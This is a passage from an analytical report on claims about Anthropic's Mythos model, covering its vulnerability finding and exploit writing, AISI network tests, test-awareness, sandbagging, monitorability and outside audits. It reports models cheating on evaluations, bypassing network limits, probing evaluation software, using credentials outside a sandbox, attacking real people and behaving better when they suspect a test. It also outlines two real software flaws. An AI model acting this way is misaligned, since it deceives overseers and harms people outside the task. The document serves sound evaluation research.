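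On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett made the meeting sound more routine. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that he told Fox News the bankers were already in town and Bessent had "brought them over". Canadian officials met their own banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

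No outside tester had yet published a result. The system card summarised work by testers it didn't name, but that summary was Anthropic's own account. One of Claims Journal's sources said Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement. Anyone who took the Treasury's alarm as confirmation of Anthropic's claims was therefore probably treating Anthropic's own account as independent evidence.

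The meeting was some evidence, because the administration had no obvious wish to promote the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. Officials who acted on a warning from a company they distrusted presumably found something in the briefing persuasive.

Bessent and Powell also chose a response that would do little harm if the warning was false. They told banks to check their defences, which banks have reason to do anyway because they face hackers. Even a small probability of danger would justify that, so Bessent and Powell didn't need to know whether Mythos was as good as Anthropic said.

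### Finding flaws

Other companies soon tried to reproduce two of Anthropic's examples. One was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. FreeBSD's file-sharing service copies part of an incoming request into a space with room for 96 bytes, but checks only that the data is no longer than 400 bytes. An attacker can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take over the machine.

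The other, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has acknowledged receiving. An attacker can crash the machine by making it delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one. This requires a number low enough to pass one check and high enough to pass another, which should be impossible. But OpenBSD compares two numbers, *a* and *b*, by checking whether *a* − *b* is negative in 32-bit arithmetic. That arithmetic wraps around, so the result is wrong when the numbers are about 2³¹ apart. A number that far from the values it is compared with passes both checks.

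AISLE, a start-up in Prague, builds its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had an interest in showing that nobody needs Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, cut the relevant function out of each program and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (pieces of text). GPT-OSS-120b fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, and another model recovered part of it. Fort concluded that much of the analysis Anthropic had shown off was already widely available.

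Fort acknowledges that the models had a lot of help. They didn't have to search an operating system for the right function, and some of the prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap around. A reader, Chase Brower, also pointed out a problem with the test itself on X. Brower had given one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions.

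| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Total** | **18 of 18** | **12 of 18** |

The models flagged the flawed code 100% of the time and the repaired code 67% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.67, or about 1.5. If a function has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, a flag from a randomly chosen model in this group raises that chance to only about 1.5%. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a tool with these error rates would flag all 10 along with about 6,660 harmless ones.

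That is probably too harsh on the small models, since newly repaired code looks more like flawed code than most harmless code does. GPT-OSS-120b also made no mistakes, but three runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, and in another of Fort's tests the same model called harmless code critical. Fort says the result supports his main argument, that the system built around a model has to filter out such errors and matters more than the model. He may be right, but a perfect score on flawed code alone was very weak evidence that small models could do what Mythos did.

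Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes tests of three leading commercial models and two Chinese ones on the same two flaws, with eight attempts per model on each flaw. When the models had to search the whole file, none of the 80 attempts gave a fully correct account of the flaw, and only three named the right function as the main finding. When shown only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three commercial models recognised the problem every time.

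Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a language model looks at it, and it has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such software. Still, its results fit AISLE's after accounting for how much help the models were given. Neither company tested Mythos itself, so neither could measure how much better it was. Anthropic also made a bigger effort than Semgrep, with about a thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost almost $20,000 in total.

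Software maintainers are better placed to judge, because they have to decide whether a reported flaw needs fixing. Someone ran Mythos on cURL, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, and sent the results to cURL's creator, Daniel Stenberg. Of the five vulnerabilities reported as confirmed, Stenberg's team found that one was real but of low severity, three were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort quotes Stenberg calling the hype "primarily marketing". Fort had a rival product to promote, but Stenberg was judging reports about his own software.

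Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after using Mythos. It had worked with Anthropic before and may have wanted the partnership to look good, but it probably would not have shipped 271 needless fixes for that reason. Mythos probably had less to find in cURL because cURL is a far smaller program than Firefox, and AISLE and others had already been scanning it for months.

Fort also compares the two systems by counting public credits for flaws. On FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic had three each. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE had five, one of them shared with Anthropic. These counts show that AISLE can find serious flaws in well-tested software, but they are less useful for ranking the two systems because most of Anthropic's findings were still secret.

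Anthropic later published fuller counts. Ottenheimer, a hostile critic, points out that Anthropic's total of 23,019 findings was the model's own unchecked output, and that the model had rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 and found 90.6% of them real. Ottenheimer is right that a finding isn't a confirmed flaw. Still, people had confirmed almost 1,600 flaws, although some may have been less serious than the model's ratings indicated.

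So Mythos could find many real flaws, as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation in April, though a reasonable one. The cURL result is a good reason not to assume that 90% of the model's reports will be correct on every program, especially when people other than Anthropic's specialists run the scan.

### Turning flaws into attacks

Attackers need to exploit flaws as well as find them, and Mythos stood out more at exploiting them. On FreeBSD, it found the flaw and wrote a working attack without human help. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only 200 at a time, so Mythos split it across six requests. Fort asked the small models how they would get round a similar limit. None proposed this solution, though some proposed others that Fort didn't test.

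Four tests compared Mythos with other models.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison | What made it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 | No browser sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised page |
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, the engine in Chrome | Full control of the engine on 21 | Other models in the same set-up: 0 | The model received each flaw and its repair |
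| ExploitGym: 898 known flaws in widely used software | 157 successes in two hours each | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 | The model received each flaw, and some defences were off |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had completed it | No active defenders |

The system card explains that almost all of the 181 successful Firefox runs relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts successful runs, not different ways into the browser. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than the company's older models.

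*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic post, reports the next two results. Anthropic had a stake in them and ran the Mythos trials itself, but academics had built both tests. A program scores ExploitBench attempts, and the benchmark's creators, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, verified Anthropic's results. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, wrote that Mythos had carried out an attack plan that he and another expert had dismissed as too complicated, and his account is hard to explain as marketing.

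Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the network test. It has no product to sell, but it relies on developers for early access to their models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, so AISI had also built a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into and take over. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

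With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be useful to criminals, who can choose among many targets. At that rate, someone who attacked five such networks would have an 83% chance of breaking into at least one, if the outcomes were independent.

The institute cautioned that it had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network, that no defenders were watching, and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, based on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so this wasn't much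 evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Anthropic reported failures too. Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. Its successful attacks on Linux all required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. Outside testers found that it couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

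These limits narrow Anthropic's claim but don't refute it. The company's own figures, the academic tests and the government test all showed a large improvement over earlier models at exploiting flaws. Sceptics who focused on whether small models could recognise the same flaws were mostly arguing about a different skill from exploiting them.

### Whether other models could do the same

Withholding a model does little to protect anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up with Mythos before long, but by holding it back, the company implied that it was well ahead for the moment.

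Mythos's lead in finding flaws was smaller than the announcement suggested. AISLE had been finding serious flaws with other models since mid-2025, and Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that many cybersecurity professors considered Mythos "pretty much more of the same". Mythos did have a real lead on exploits in April, and even Fort doesn't claim that AISLE can match it on those.

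Mythos's lead didn't last long. By mid-June, Fort had reported that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a similar level in its cyber tests. ExploitGym reported that one other model could often write exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In another of Anthropic's tests, where models had to steal simulated money from 12 flawed financial programs, Mythos took $35 million and the next-best model about $20 million.

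In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Less than three weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public. A US government order took it offline within days. OpenAI announced its broad release of Astra in August. Neither release made unrestricted hacking tools generally available, but at least one competitor had caught up with Mythos on important tests in about two months.

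This doesn't make the April claim false. Defenders can use a two-month head start, provided that they manage to repair things during it.

### Whether a general release would have done serious harm

Anthropic's most important claim is the hardest to check. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued at the time that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into essentially all the world's software. Swire and Martin took Mythos seriously but expected much less damage. Swire pointed out that security chiefs and vendors have good reason to emphasise the worst case, and Martin said organisations rarely lose business "by predicting calamity".

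The tests can't settle this, because they measured only what Mythos could do and not what people would have done with it. Anthropic didn't release the model, so nobody found out. OpenAI eventually published the full version of GPT-2, and people could see that little happened. But for Mythos, even no attacks at all would be weak evidence against the warning, because most potential attackers never had the model.

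A general release could still have been a mistake even if the harm would have been modest. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. If releasing Mythos had raised that by 1% for two months, the damage would have been around $800 million. That would justify some delay, but it would be far less harmful than a collapse of the world's software.

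Holding the model back also protected people only to the extent that defenders used the time, and repairs started slowly. Carlini and colleagues say that only a tiny share of the flaws had been fixed in April because human reviewers had to validate the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. This avoided flooding maintainers with work, but it took time. In the later counts that Ottenheimer cites, people had still checked only about 8% of the model's findings.

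None of this is evidence that Mythos was harmless. After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else. AI had made finding flaws much faster than these later steps. A backlog of real, unrepaired flaws is more dangerous once other models can find them too. Slow repairs therefore weaken the case that holding Mythos back did much good, but they also make the underlying danger look somewhat worse.

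Repairs can help attackers for a while, because anyone can study a published repair to learn what was wrong and attack machines that haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws and had it pick the 40 that looked most exploitable. It wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Users who take months to install updates would be exposed to such attacks even if every maintainer repaired flaws quickly.

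Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim of harm. At a hearing on 11 June, he said the head of US Cyber Command, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." People online took this to mean an AI had hacked the National Security Agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency had reportedly used Mythos to test its own defences.

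If Warner's account is accurate, it goes well beyond what AISI found, because classified systems should be far better defended than the institute's simulated network. But Warner was repeating what someone else had told him while arguing for a law requiring tests before release, and the agency hasn't published its findings. The outcome would depend heavily on the testers' initial access and the other tools they used. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner's remark in *The Economist*, later said that reading it literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats.

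## What tests can show about a system

A test's result depends on its set-up. It describes how one model, with certain tools and a certain budget, performed on certain tasks, and people then use it to support claims about what the model would do in other settings.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success shows that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had bad luck, too little time or the wrong tools.

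Testers can put a number on bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that all of n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of that happening is:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Runs, all failures | Success rate the model could still have (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

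A model that fails ten times out of ten might still succeed about a quarter of the time, and testers need 299 straight failures to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. An attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time also needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers who stop at ten attempts therefore learn little about what a patient attacker could do, although a real company might notice the first few dozen attempts.

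More runs don't help if the set-up is bad. The formula bounds the model's success rate only with the elicitation the testers used, meaning their prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 25% chance that the testers' set-up would never reveal the danger if it existed. However many times the testers fail to find the danger, its probability can't fall below 0.05/0.85, or about 6%, unless they try something different.

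### How a test can miss an ability

*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what must be true before a model's failure on tests counts as evidence that it is safe. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm. They must have chosen practice tasks that any model capable of the real harm could also do. They must also have brought out the model's full ability.

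Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Testers then only need to do better than criminals could, and a developer can help by giving them a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. They don't see how anyone could justify the assumptions for a model acting by itself, because there is no human attacker to compare it with and it might use a route that no person would think of. They want developers to publish their assumptions and have outside experts review the reasons for them, and they want development halted if the reasons are inadequate. Halting development on those grounds is close to the strict burden of proof and has the same drawback. Even without that step, the list is useful because an official can ask about the assumptions when a developer reports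 that a model failed.

Computing time is probably the simplest thing to get wrong. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited one set of hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which made models easier to compare but understated what they could do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in other experiments. In December 2026, an OpenAI model took over AISI's hardest network using 73.1 million tokens in its median run. With a limit of 2.5 million, that run would have stopped about 3% of the way through and been recorded as a failure.

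A model may also fail a test on purpose. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might sandbag a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The report also mentions that people could instruct a model to do so. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because it doesn't require the model to have aims of its own, and a developer whose model is about to cross an expensive threshold has a commercial motive to give that instruction.

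Sandbagging is hard to recognise from test scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that this might be sandbagging, though he admitted he was more worried about sandbagging in general than about those scores. Noise or changes in training could equally explain a small drop. Training a model directly on the test tasks should make deliberate failure harder to keep up, which gives testers another reason to want the kind of access Barnett and Thiergart describe.

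### How a test can exaggerate an ability

The tests of Mythos Preview were easier than real attacks for several reasons, including missing defences and flaws that the testers had already pointed out. A model can also make a test easier by cheating.

AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Models looked up answers online, bypassed network restrictions, probed the evaluation software and attacked systems unrelated to the task. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers trained the models. Cheating can therefore raise a model's score, and a comparison between a model that cheats and one that doesn't may rank the less capable model higher.

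A test result can still be useful when the model cheats. AISI set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. A model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an effort to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This failed, but AISI said it could have worked against a less secure set-up. The run was useless as a measure of the intended skill, but it was probably better evidence of what the model would do when stuck than anything the testers had planned.

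If a model solves the same task twelve times, the testers know that it is reliable at that task, but they still have a sample of only one task.

### The December 2026 network test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a chain of weaknesses planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no intentional way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

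The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the research section's administrator password. AISI gave it that objective and no other guidance.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
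| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The five hours in Engadget's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, about a third of its median. If we reverse the earlier formula, 12 successes out of 12 show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this network is at least 78%.

But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake AISI made in the network's router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test starting points both inside and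 outside the network in the next version.

The mistake removes most of the support for the claim that the models can break into a well-protected company from outside, but it does much less to weaken the claim that they can take over such a network once they have a foothold. Real attackers often get a foothold by stealing a password or tricking an employee, so the second ability is dangerous even without the first. The head start can't fully explain the models' success, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same network, presumably with the same faulty router, and never succeeded. AISI also turned off internet access, so the models couldn't look anything up. It saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier networks.

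The other limits mostly concern the defences. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This is the right way to measure ability, but it means the result isn't evidence about what a member of the public could get the models to do.

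AISI wrote that its findings were "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is true of the models' ability, because a test that a model always passes can't show how much more it could do, and AISI hadn't tried giving the models better tools or a human helper. The findings don't set a floor on how the models would do against a defended company, because a security team might catch them early.

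According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result wasn't proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He advised organisations to patch faster, cut unnecessary connections to the internet and review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Most of this would still be useful if the models turned out to be worse at real attacks than at Zero Energy.

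### Models that suspect a test

Developers also test conduct, for example by giving a model a chance to break a rule and checking whether it does. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good conduct may not carry over to real use. By contrast, breaking into Zero Energy shows an ability even if the model knew it was being tested.

Models seem to recognise tests more and more often. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model had shown awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two figures come from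 different tests and don't measure quite the same thing, but the increase is clear. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A made-up example shows how much it could matter if a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a test of conduct, while a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time when it mistakes the test for real work. A pass is then five times as likely from the good model, and ten passes in independent scenarios would be almost conclusive evidence that a model is good. Now suppose the bad model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and always behaves well when it does. It passes about 97% of the time, so a pass is only 1.03 times as likely from the good model. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the model was good would be only 58% confident after ten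 passes.

In the worst case, a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. But a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. Researchers have studied how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, with differing results.

In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced less awareness of being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of the improvement.

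A more recent experiment found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

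OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

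A model's score seems to depend on what it thinks the testers want. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of the planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing the prompts. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved its score a long way up or down.

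This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed that the test measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. If so, a developer can't correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because the error can go in either direction depending on how each model interprets each test. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

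A developer's assurances are hard to interpret when its models may recognise tests. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, even before those two models were released, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised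 tests. Some of the improvement is probably real, but 3.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would do this in real use.

Misbehaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the incident to find out why, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that the rate of misbehaviour will be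 the same in real use, but they don't make the misbehaviour harmless.

Testers can get around some of these problems by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

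### Whether behaviour can rule out hidden aims

Some researchers think no improvement to these tests would be enough to support certain claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had it. Yet they find that laws and guidelines, including California's SB 53, increasingly presume evidence that such dangers are absent.

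They accept behaviour in ordinary tests as sufficient evidence that a model has an ability, or that its bias stays within stated limits. They object to using it to show that a model has no hidden objective, won't deceive anyone, or lacks any catastrophic ability.

For those claims they also want evidence from inside the model, and they propose a voluntary trial. To support a claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, for example, the developer would first train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect when a request calls for refusal. It would then disable parts of the model to find the ones that refusal depends on. Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training to check that the mechanism appeared during that training. An independent verifier would set minimum standards beforehand, repeat the work in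 a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publish the outcome even if the repetition failed.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%, but they admit that the methods are immature. Probes and small-scale versions of the second step are practical now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure isn't yet practical on the largest models. A developer could also train a model to score well on a probe. Seth and Sankarapu hope that three separate lines of evidence would be harder to fake than one. If the trial fails, they would have governments narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

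A more basic problem is that the trial accepts only claims that a verifier can check against a set of examples, such as refusing a certain type of request, and testers can already observe refusals. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to put in that form, because nobody knows what the examples should be. As with any failed search, a probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong thing. So the trial would improve the evidence for claims that behaviour already partly supports, but might do little for the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most.

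Supporters of behavioural tests can reply that officials only need to know whether the probability of danger is above or below a threshold, and that evidence can change that probability without being conclusive. The argument about identical records assumes a model that hides its objective every time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with AI agents that keep adjusting a scenario to draw out misbehaviour. More varied situations give a model more chances to reveal a hidden objective. Models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of Hsu and Arnesen's test cases but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, so monitoring real use avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The flawed test was still somewhat informative, because models that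 did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

This is a good reply where misbehaviour is fairly common and people can undo the damage. A model that deceives users once in a thousand tasks will soon do so in a monitored task. The reply is weaker for an objective that would affect behaviour only in some rare situation, such as an unguarded chance to copy the model's own weights, because months of ordinary work would look the same with or without it. OpenAI concedes that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use and that its monitors may miss others. It uses the auditing agents to look for these failures, but doing so puts the model back in a test.

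A developer can avoid the question of a model's aims with a control argument, which relies on safeguards instead. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a separate and useful kind of argument. However, it works only if the model cannot defeat the safeguards, and the evidence for that is a series of failed attempts.

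## Whether outsiders can check what a developer says

Outsiders need a developer's permission to try to defeat its safeguards and to get most evidence about its unreleased models. The access they need depends on the claim they want to check.

| Claim | What an outsider needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do something harmful | A version without safeguards, and enough computing time | The model refuses, and the outsider mistakes this for inability |
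| The model behaves well | Its written reasoning, and logs from training and real use | The developer shows only the good runs |
| The safeguards work | The system as customers get it, and the power to switch off each safeguard in turn | The outsider tests a stricter version than the one on sale |
| The company follows its own rules | Decision records, records of computing use, and private interviews with staff | The outsider sees only the written policy |

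It also matters who picks the evidence. Suppose a developer ran 100 tests on a model and misreported three of them. An auditor who repeats 20 tests at random has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the three. If the developer picks the 20, the chance may be zero. Training records also help, because they can show that the developer trained the model on the test questions or trained another model it never mentioned.

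### From verifiable claims to assurance levels

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had been publishing ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his co-authors wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, statements specific enough that others can offer evidence for or against them. They proposed ten mechanisms to help, including outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, shared records of incidents, and secure hardware.

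*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on outside audits. It found that in late 2025 most evaluators still had only the access that ordinary customers have and worked under confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes didn't name them. It proposes four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it could catch | Deception that could survive it | Rough cost |
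|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; anything outside the samples | $1 million or more |
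| 3 | Years; every model, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

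In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected the second by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might be ready during 2027 if people invested in them soon. The costs are loose guesses, but even if they are several times too low, they are small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. (Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if audits became standard.)

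A sound audit can still go out of date quickly, because the developer may relax a filter, add a tool or swap the model behind a product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. If there is a 5% chance each week of a change that undoes a finding, the finding has a 54% chance of still holding after 12 weeks and 26% after 26 weeks. An official with an old audit should therefore ask what the developer has changed since.

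An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many models at once, and an internal research model may have broader permissions and fewer safeguards than the audited product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

### What a safety case adds

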